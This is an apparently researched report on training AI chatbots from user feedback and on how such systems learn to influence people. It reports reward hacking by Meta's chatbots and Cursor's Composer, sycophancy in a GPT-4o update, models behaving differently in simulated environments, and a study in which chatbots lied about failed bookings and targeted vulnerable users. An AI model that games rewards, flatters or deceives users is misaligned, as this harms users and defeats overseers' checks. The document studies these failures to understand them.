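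Meta then trained a larger chatbot on helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own prompts and reward model. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three chatbots that differed only in that weight. A training run took one to two days on 256 high-end chips. Meta then tested the three chatbots on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

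| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Training led the chatbots to exploit this habit, a form of reward hacking. When one user typed nonsense, the chatbot with the strongest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye.

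The researchers also checked whether the reward model could predict A/B test results. They had it score ten earlier chatbots' replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in hearts that the tests had found. Meta hadn't trained any of those ten chatbots to get hearts, so this result alone doesn't show whether the predictions stay accurate when a chatbot is trained to get them.

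The reward model's average predicted scores for the three new chatbots rose by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, and both figures fall within the margins of error of the live results. Real people did leave more hearts for the chatbot that overused goodbyes, so the reward model was roughly right even about that one. Predicting hearts more accurately would not have fixed the problem, which lay in what people use hearts for.

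Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. Based on their figures, hearts appear to be a weak indicator of retention. A 28% rise takes hearts from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. Even if the link between hearts and retention were causal, this rise would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. If half of users normally stay, detecting that change would take more than a billion people per version.

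### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, in just under a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the fifth, which combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

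Automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

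New York Times reporting makes this remedy look less certain. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, four of whom said that people who tried the new version, called HH internally, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI's two statements don't mention this result, although the longer one lists usage patterns among its A/B test measures. If the employees are right, a slower signal, daily return, also favoured the flattering version. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

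The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings than Meta's experiment is about hearts, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that isolates the ratings' effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the version OpenAI restored. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was the default for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved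 other versions.

### Monthly updates to Meta's AI characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models behind these characters. Meta released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people chatted and 19.4% in how much active users chatted.

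The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team also built models that predicted users' reactions, but decided that these were unsuitable as a direct reward and used the predictions only to help select examples for an earlier stage of training. Users tend to wait for the final answer before leaving a thumbs-up, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups would learn to give long answers instead of asking clarifying questions. Users also tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, a habit that produced Meta AI's goodbyes. The rate of thumbs-ups differs between romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can score well by recognizing the topic and ignoring the quality of the reply.

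Annotators' judgements can be over-optimized too. The reward model preferred the replies of the chatbot's twelfth version to those of its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations with ordinary users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations with internal testers. Live users chatted about as regularly as before, but 2.9% less when they did. Emoji use also spiked. The team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions raised engagement again.

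Nie and colleagues also ran the most direct test of data freshness in a chatbot. They trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, users chatted 10.6% more, and 1.6% more regularly, with the copy trained on recent conversations than with the other copy. Fresh data helped the company get what it was optimizing for, but the test didn't measure whether users were better off.

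Old judgements also became much less useful for predicting new ones. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch, but in only 56–58% of those collected over the next three months. Its successors, each trained on a new batch, reached 72–74% on that batch and did no worse on the old ones. The old judgements were still correct, but they covered too little of what came up in the newer conversations.

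### Two-day cycles on a mental-health chatbot

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster loop on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The loop changes the chatbot's written instructions but not the underlying model. AI agents read recent conversations, look for patterns in what went badly, and write new instructions. Clinicians review these candidates, and up to three are then tested against the current instructions in live use for about 48 hours. The company adopts the candidate that most increases the share of users who return the next day, provided it doesn't worsen safety or sycophancy.

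The agents' work takes about an hour and costs $66. The live test limits the speed of the process, because measuring whether users return the next day takes a day.

The measured gains over eight cycles compounded to 29.4%. Much of this was luck, because each cycle adopted the candidate with the best measured result, and the typical standard error was 3.1%, larger than the estimated 1.9% spread in the candidates' true effects. After shrinking each estimate towards the average, the researchers put the total gain at 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the eight cycles produced a gain that was convincing by itself.

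An average candidate was estimated to be about 1% better than the instructions it competed against. Over seven successful cycles, that advantage accounts for more than half of the adjusted gain, and choosing the best candidate accounts for the rest. Writing new variants after every round thus contributed more than picking among them, as in the earlier headline example. It also let a small company make progress with tests too noisy to trust individually.

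On Ash, one of the two convincing gains in next-day return came from instructions to be "honest over agreeable". But in another cycle, candidate instructions meant to shorten replies had an acceptable effect on retention even though 13.8% of the resulting messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the current instructions. The separate check excluded the candidate, which retention alone would not have ruled out.

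Slingshot would rather optimize for symptom relief, but Zhu and colleagues say relief takes too long to appear for the company to test each change against it. They cite research in which people who used the chatbot Ash more also improved more. This is limited support for using retention as a proxy for symptom relief, because people who are getting better may also be more willing to keep using Ash.

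### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its autocomplete feature, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key or ignore by continuing to type. Cursor says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that it releases new versions throughout the day to learn from these choices. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, each cycle of release and learning takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before, while being interrupted less often.

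In March 2026 the company described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that each cycle takes about five hours. It collects billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and runs automated tests. If the tests show no serious regression, the new version goes live.

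One reason to train on live use is that simulated programmers are hard to make realistic. Another is that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it to get a better reward, as Federico Cassano, who led research on a later Composer model, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

In a live A/B test, the trained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error. It also didn't compare five-hour updates with weekly ones, so the results support training on live feedback but don't show how much the faster updates contributed.

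Composer learned two forms of reward hacking. Cursor had discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, because it then received no penalty for failing. The engineers fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers saw the share of replies with edits falling steeply and changed the reward.

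Jackson and colleagues argue that frequent updates make over-optimization less likely because the model being trained stays close to the one that produced the data. Suppose users prefer shorter explanations, but only down to about 50 words. If a model trains for a week on feedback about 200-word explanations, training will keep pushing it toward shorter ones, and it may end up at 20 words. With new data every five hours, the feedback would include users' complaints once explanations became too short, and the model would stop near 50. The failure of Meta's twelfth character model, whose replies had moved beyond the range where its reward model was reliable, makes this mechanism plausible.

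But fresh data corrects only the mistakes that users react against. If people keep giving more thumbs-up as a chatbot grows more flattering, each new batch of data will favor still more flattery. Faster updates would then make the chatbot reach the same level of flattery sooner.

They also argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real programmers notice when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. This is often true of code, because a program that doesn't run is easy to notice and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. But if an edit contains a security flaw that nobody notices for months, it would still count as an edit the user kept.

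Neither hack strongly supports the argument. Both exploited the way Cursor converted reactions into rewards, so users' displeasure never reached the model. The engineers caught the second by monitoring the edit rate, and they don't report that complaints revealed either one. They acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since a model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores reactions.

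The GPT-4o update is mixed evidence for the same argument. Within three days of wide release, users' public complaints and the company's own monitoring revealed a fault that the A/B test, whose results favoured the update, had missed. An automatic loop that retrained the model on thumbs ratings every five hours would have made about a dozen more updates between Friday and Sunday night.

Cursor expects its feedback to slow down as Composer takes on longer tasks. Users will respond every few hours or less often, but they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That judgement may be sounder, yet it gives little information about which step went wrong. For Composer 2.5, a later model, Cursor points out that one error among hundreds of tool calls hardly changes the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserted a written hint at the point of the error and trained the model towards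 what it would have done with the hint.

### Models that learned to target vulnerable users

Averages from live tests can hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users because causing such harm to real people would be unethical.

The researchers started with a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards highly rated conversations and away from badly rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated version. In each of four settings, the simulated users had a weakness that the chatbot could exploit.

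| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user took the action and enjoyed it at first | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

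These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background details and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when those details didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

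Such a chatbot could easily pass a test of average satisfaction. If the 2% gave 50% more good ratings and everyone else's ratings stayed the same, the total would rise by 1%, which would look like a small success.

The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data to prevent the harm. This improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. They also had a separate language model remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced the harm in several settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

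The main limit of the study is that the researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users, so it shows that training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit such weaknesses but does not measure how common they are. Williams and colleagues describe their risky-action setting as unrealistic. The background details also gave the chatbot clear clues about each user, although chatbots that remember past conversations may have similar clues about real people. The harm also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over conversations of up to ten turns did not make the harm notably worse, but the researchers found this training unstable and expect better methods to change the result.

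### Signal, speed and volume

Failures occurred at almost every speed in these cases.

| System | Signal | Time until the signal arrives | Time between updates | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Thumbs ratings, among others | Seconds to minutes | About ten weeks | Flattery |
| Meta's AI characters | Annotators' choices, then a week of use | Days | About a month | Over-optimized replies |
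| Ash | Return the next day | One to two days | Two days or more | Flattery in one candidate, which a check blocked |
| Composer | Edits kept, dissatisfied follow-ups | Up to an hour | As little as five hours | Invalid requests, needless questions |

The kind of failure depended mainly on the feedback signal. Rewarding hearts led chatbots to say goodbye because people leave hearts at the end of conversations, and Composer asked needless questions because its reward never penalized a missing edit. Meta's experiment is the clearest evidence, since its three chatbots used the same data and differed only in the weight on hearts. The speed of feedback was the same for the harmless version and the one with obvious reward hacking.

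There is less evidence about speed. Meta's test of recent conversations shows that fresher data makes optimization more effective, and Ash's eight cycles show how small gains can accumulate when rounds are short. Neither measured whether the same chatbot caused more harm under fast updates than under slow ones. In the simulations, a few rounds of training produced manipulation, so a rule that only spaced updates further apart might delay it without preventing it.

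The volume of feedback affects which signals a company can use and which groups a model can learn about. If one reply in 1,000 gets a reaction, an app that gives 10,000 replies a day would need about 27 years to collect as many reactions as the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set. Learning to target a small group also takes many replies, because few of the reactions come from that group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, only one reply in 50,000 gets a reaction from a vulnerable user. If a model needed 1,000 of those reactions, the small app would have to give 50 million replies, which would take nearly 14 years. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so it would give that many replies within a day even if each person sent only one message a week.

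## Learning to influence people from stored data and simulated users

Instead of collecting all its feedback from current users, an app can learn from responses that other people gave years ago, use a language model to simulate its audience, or rely on what a language model has learned from human writing. Each method uses predictions in place of some live feedback, meaning people's responses to what the system is showing them now.

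| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Old messages and people's recorded responses to them | A predicted response to a new message | The new message or audience differs from the old ones |
| Simulated users | A message and a description of a person, given to a language model | A simulated reaction | The language model has a mistaken idea of how such people react |
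| Knowledge from human text | An instruction to a language model, such as "persuade this person" | The message itself | Common beliefs about what persuades people are wrong |

### Meta's advertising text model

Facebook offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the tool's language model on records of past clicks. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad with the same picture and target audience. The researchers turned these records into about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click rate than the other, using only texts with at least 2,000 views. They trained a reward model on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter language model to write texts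 that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model picked the better text in new pairs only about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many pairs were probably almost equal. If scores and click rates follow bell curves, an accuracy of A corresponds to a correlation of

r = sin(π × (A − ½)),

which is 0.22 here. In the earlier example of headlines with a 5% click rate and a true spread of 0.25 points, a live test with about 380 readers per headline would be equally reliable.

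Such a weak reward model can still be useful because it can score any number of texts without showing them to anyone. By the best-of-k formula, using it to choose among 2,000 headlines would gain 0.19 points, slightly more than testing 20 headlines on 1,000 live readers each. This estimate assumes the reward model is as reliable for the most unusual headlines as for ordinary ones.

Meta tested the new model for ten weeks in early 2024. It randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or an improved version of the tool's previous model, which had only learned to imitate good ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with the new model (roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%). The 95% interval for the relative gain runs from under 1% to 13%.

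Some of this gain may have come from live selection among more texts rather than from better writing. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more text variations, and Facebook's delivery system favours whichever variation performs best. The older model had not learned from clicks at all, so the test measures what learning from stored clicks adds, but doesn't compare stored clicks with live ones.

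Training required no new responses, but it drew on many old ones. For the reinforcement learning stage, Meta used about 5.5 million texts from the same kind of records. Each had at least 2,000 views, for a total of at least 11 billion.

### Predicting experiments with simulated users

A company without such records can ask a language model how people would react. Language models are often good at this when the question resembles ones researchers have already studied. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics research.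 The predictions were less reliable for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Some of the accuracy may also come from memory, since the models' training data may have included descriptions of famous experiments.

Training language models on real responses improves their simulations of people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of its training, their best model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the same model without this training.

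Predicting which version of a web page will win an A/B test has proved much harder. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports tests by Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions. Its researchers showed Google's Gemini 3 Flash screenshots from 330 real A/B tests. The model's predictions had a Cohen's κ of 0.14, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and a larger model did no better. On the tests with statistically significant winners, κ was 0.11, which chance could explain.

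Ordinary accuracy would have hidden this failure. The new version had won about 76% of the tests in the collection, so a rule that always picked it would have been right that often without using any information about the pages.

The researchers then let the model abstain when its repeated votes disagreed. On the half of the tests where the model was most confident, κ rose to about 0.3. But when they applied a stricter version of this rule to new tests, κ was −0.10. That check covered only 33 predictions, so it doesn't settle whether the model's confident predictions are useful.

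Adding more simulated judges helped little because they made the same mistakes. Judges based on different models or prompts agreed closely with each other but only weakly with the real results. Dooskin estimates that a panel of 16 votes was about as informative as two independent votes. Compared with a single vote, 16 independent votes would cut random error by 75%, but two would cut it by only 29%. A company could simulate a million users and get a very precise estimate of the language model's average answer, which may still be wrong. Fifteen human experts also largely agreed with each other and did no better than chance.

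Companies can correct some of these errors if they have data from past experiments on real people. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat a simulated response as an early measure that stands in for the real outcome, like the surrogate indexes platforms use for retention. They train a second model on past experiments to convert simulated responses into expected human ones. This works if the simulated response captures everything about the message that affects people, and if the relationship between simulated and real responses holds for new messages.

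One evaluation used 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Among real readers, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The language model's predictions implied a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The two most flexible correction methods gave estimates of 0.072 and 0.079 points, which were statistically compatible with the real effect but only about two thirds as large.

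The second condition is hardest to meet for a new kind of message, where skipping the live test would save the most. In a test by Persson and colleagues on artificial data, their correction was off by 0.12 for a kind of change it had learned from. It was off by 0.14 in the other direction for a new kind that worked partly through a channel the simulation missed. Checking the method on past experiments doesn't reveal the error for new kinds of change.

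### Using predictions to start a bandit

A system can use both predictions and live responses. Ye and colleagues compared a bandit algorithm, a language model trained on Upworthy's past tests, and their own method, which combines the two. They simulated the clicks using Upworthy's recorded click rates.

| Views per headline | Combined method's gain over the bandit | Combined method's gain over prediction alone |
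|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 600 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.0% |

Prediction alone beat the bandit at 200 or fewer views per headline, roughly matched it at 400 to 600, and lost to it at 800 or more. The combined method worked best when each prediction carried as much weight as 1,000 real views.

The prediction's value depends on training the model with real clicks. When asked to choose the catchiest headline, GPT-4 was right about 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 47% for the trained model. Accuracy improved only slowly with more training data. In a related method, training on 70% of the archive instead of 20% raised accuracy from 44% to 46%.

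In *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on real users of a comics app run by the South Korean company Naver Webtoon. The app shows readers' comments to attract new readers to a comic. GPT-4.1 estimates each comment's click rate from its text before the comment is shown. Thompson sampling, the algorithm that chooses which comments to show, gives this estimate as much weight as 40 views. The median comment got only 12 views in a week, so after a week the estimate still made up about 77% of the evidence about that comment. In the live test, the estimates helped most when feedback was sparse, and the gains were largest after a few real responses had come in.

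Bad predictions can make a bandit perform worse. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's predictions in a news simulation. The predictions reduced regret from 32 clicks to 26 when the researchers asked the model how likely the reader was to click, but increased it to 35 when they asked a more abstract question about rewards. They ran each version once for 100 rounds, so chance may explain much of the difference.

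A few stored human judgements can also help. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) found that starting with five old comparisons from a mediocre judge cut regret by 25% to 50% in its experiments.

### Training chatbots to persuade

Records of people changing their minds are much rarer than records of clicks, which are easy to store in large numbers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that collected such records from 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues.

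The researchers used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to train a reward model that predicted how much a person's opinion would move, based on the conversation so far. In later experiments, a chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The table compares this method with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra movement in opinion, in percentage points |
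|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations | 0.3 (chance could explain it) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |

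The reward model raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making the small model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The reward model was trained on GPT-4o's conversations, but it also helped this different chatbot persuade new people. It helped commercial models less, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike. In the best-of-k formula, a smaller spread σ means a smaller gain from choosing the best reply.

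This data set is tiny for a large chatbot. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, ChatGPT would hold 56,283 conversations in about a minute. But those users don't rate their political opinions before and after each conversation. The smaller data set includes these ratings, so the researchers could train directly for persuasion, which ordinary usage data would not have allowed.

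The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of methods, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions. They estimate that 29.7% of claims would be inaccurate with that combination, compared with an average of 16.0%.

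False claims probably didn't make the chatbots more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The more persuasive chatbots made more claims of every kind, and the reward model was trained only on changes in opinion, so its training didn't teach it to penalize false claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders. The researchers told the models to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments, and the models did not learn from the participants' responses.

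The human persuaders had much more help. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The table gives effects in percentage points of opinion change.

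| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, the debaters saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written instead. They used more facts afterwards, but their measured improvement of 1.0 point could have been due to chance. Each debater had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from, too few to reveal which arguments worked.

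The AI's advantage depended on how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. So the AI didn't need special insight into its audience to win.

The AI also raised more money than the canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

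Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

This is strong evidence that an AI can influence people without first learning from their responses. But feedback from other people had already shaped the AI, because the earlier experiments had identified the best strategy and developers routinely train commercial chatbots on human ratings. A short instruction captured the lesson from tens of thousands of earlier conversations, and it worked on new people and with models built later.

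### Why a fixed reward model wears out

A reward model is most reliable for messages like those it learned from. Optimization pushes a system towards unusual messages with very high scores, and some of these score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

Suppose a language model writes headlines, and a reward model whose scores have a correlation of 0.22 with true click rates picks the one it scores highest. One headline in 1,000 is a dud, which the reward model scores 6 standard deviations above average although its true click rate is 2 below average. The table gives scores and true click rates, each in its own standard deviations.

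| Headlines compared | Winner's average score | Chance that the winner is a dud | Winner's average true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 63% | −1.00 |

The score keeps rising, but the true click rate peaks and then falls. A system that used only the score could not detect the decline. OpenAI's researchers measured this kind of over-optimization.

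Live responses are then valuable again, and the system needs relatively few of them. In the headline example, a dud's click rate would be 4.5% instead of 5%. Testing the winner against an ordinary headline would take about 30,000 readers per headline, compared with 30 million readers to test all 1,000 headlines. The company could add the result to the reward model's training data so that the same kind of dud no longer wins. Further optimization may expose a different flaw in the reward model, so the company would need to repeat the live test after each round.

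Meta's advertising model went wrong in this way during training. Training could reliably raise the reward model's score, but after a certain point the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version. A second reward model can catch errors specific to the first one's data, but not a misleading promise that gets clicks, because both models learned to predict clicks.

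The persuasion experiments put much less optimization pressure on the reward model. Choosing the best of 12 replies applies about 2.3 bits of optimization per turn, and the chatbot that wrote the replies was not being trained against the reward model. The experiments' success therefore doesn't show that the reward model would stay reliable under long reinforcement learning.

A reward model also wears out when conversations change, as the one for Meta's AI characters did within three months.

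### How much live feedback predictions replace

A prediction's value can be measured as the number of real responses that would be equally informative. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) estimated how many people's data an ordinary statistical model would need to match a language model's predictions about American households. It would need data from about 20 people for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership, so a prediction's value varies greatly even between questions about the same people.

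If a prediction is given the weight of m responses and a live test collects n, the prediction provides m/(m + n) of the evidence. For Upworthy's headlines, the best weight for the prediction was 1,000 views.

| Live views per headline | Share of the evidence that comes from the prediction |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

Upworthy's tests averaged about 3,600 views per headline. A prediction as informative as 1,000 views could replace roughly a quarter of them, and one as informative as 400, the low end of the range where prediction alone matched the bandit, could replace about a tenth. Predictions could replace most of a small site's early testing but almost none of the testing at a large platform looking for improvements of 1% or less, although the platform could still use them to decide which ideas to test.

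These percentages apply to choosing among finished messages. When Meta trained a system to write messages, it replaced all live feedback during one round of training, so a limit on new responses would not have affected that round. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding the results of machine-written ads in later rounds, but they did not measure how much that would help. For a single political conversation, a general strategy learned from other people was enough to beat experts, so learning from the new audience wasn't necessary.

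The evidence is weakest for lasting influence. Stored data can train a reward model only on outcomes that someone has recorded, and the persuasion reward model learned from opinions measured immediately after a conversation. Simulated users may also miss lasting effects, because a language model that imitates a person's next answer may not predict how months of use would change that person. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots to manipulate simulated users but did not test whether the same tactics worked on real people. Researchers could partly resolve this by training one chatbot on simulated users and another on live responses, then comparing their effects on new people several months later.

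## Ways to limit feedback and what each should do

A company or regulator could try to make an optimizing system safer by restricting the feedback it learns from. Nobody appears to have proposed or tested such limits as a general safety measure, though some exist for other purposes. Apple protects privacy by delaying some reports to advertisers, and machine-learning competitions keep scoring fair by capping how often entrants can test their models. Most predictions about how limits would affect influence are therefore inferences from bandit theory, sampling arithmetic and experiments that researchers ran for other reasons.

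The proposals closest to limiting feedback restrict something related to it. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), a draft law for American states, would make platforms compare their users with a group whose recommender stays unchanged for at least a year. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would limit how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses regular resets of the relationship between a chatbot and its user. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* links well-known failures of recommenders to flaws in how they treat the feedback loop.

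Other proposals use rate limits to curb unwanted contact or sudden popularity. The Integrity Institute's *Flatten Virality Curves* proposes capping the attention a user can receive at a multiple of their earlier reach. *Preventing Unwanted Experiences*, a presentation on a Minnesota bill, recommends "sensible rate limits" and more openness about experiments. These limits would not stop a platform from learning from every click.

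For the news app, six kinds of feedback limit might look like this.

| Limit | Example of a rule | A way round it | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The app may not use a click until a week later. | Use a faster signal that predicts clicks, such as scrolling | Have test accounts suddenly read about a rare topic, and time the app's reaction |
| Fewer updates | The app may change how it chooses headlines once a month. | Release a model that takes recent clicks as an input and so adapts without an update | Keep a copy of each version and rerun a sample of requests on it |
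| Quota | The app may read 10,000 randomly chosen responses per headline. | Record more about each response, such as reading time | Encrypt responses and have an outside body release keys only for the sample |
| Cap per person | The app may learn from at most 1,000 of a reader's responses a year. | Store the rest under a second identity | Compare the complete logs of randomly chosen readers with the training data |
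| Coarser or noisier responses | Each phone adds random errors before it reports a click. | Collect the same information repeatedly, so that the errors average out | Inspect the code and count the reports per person |
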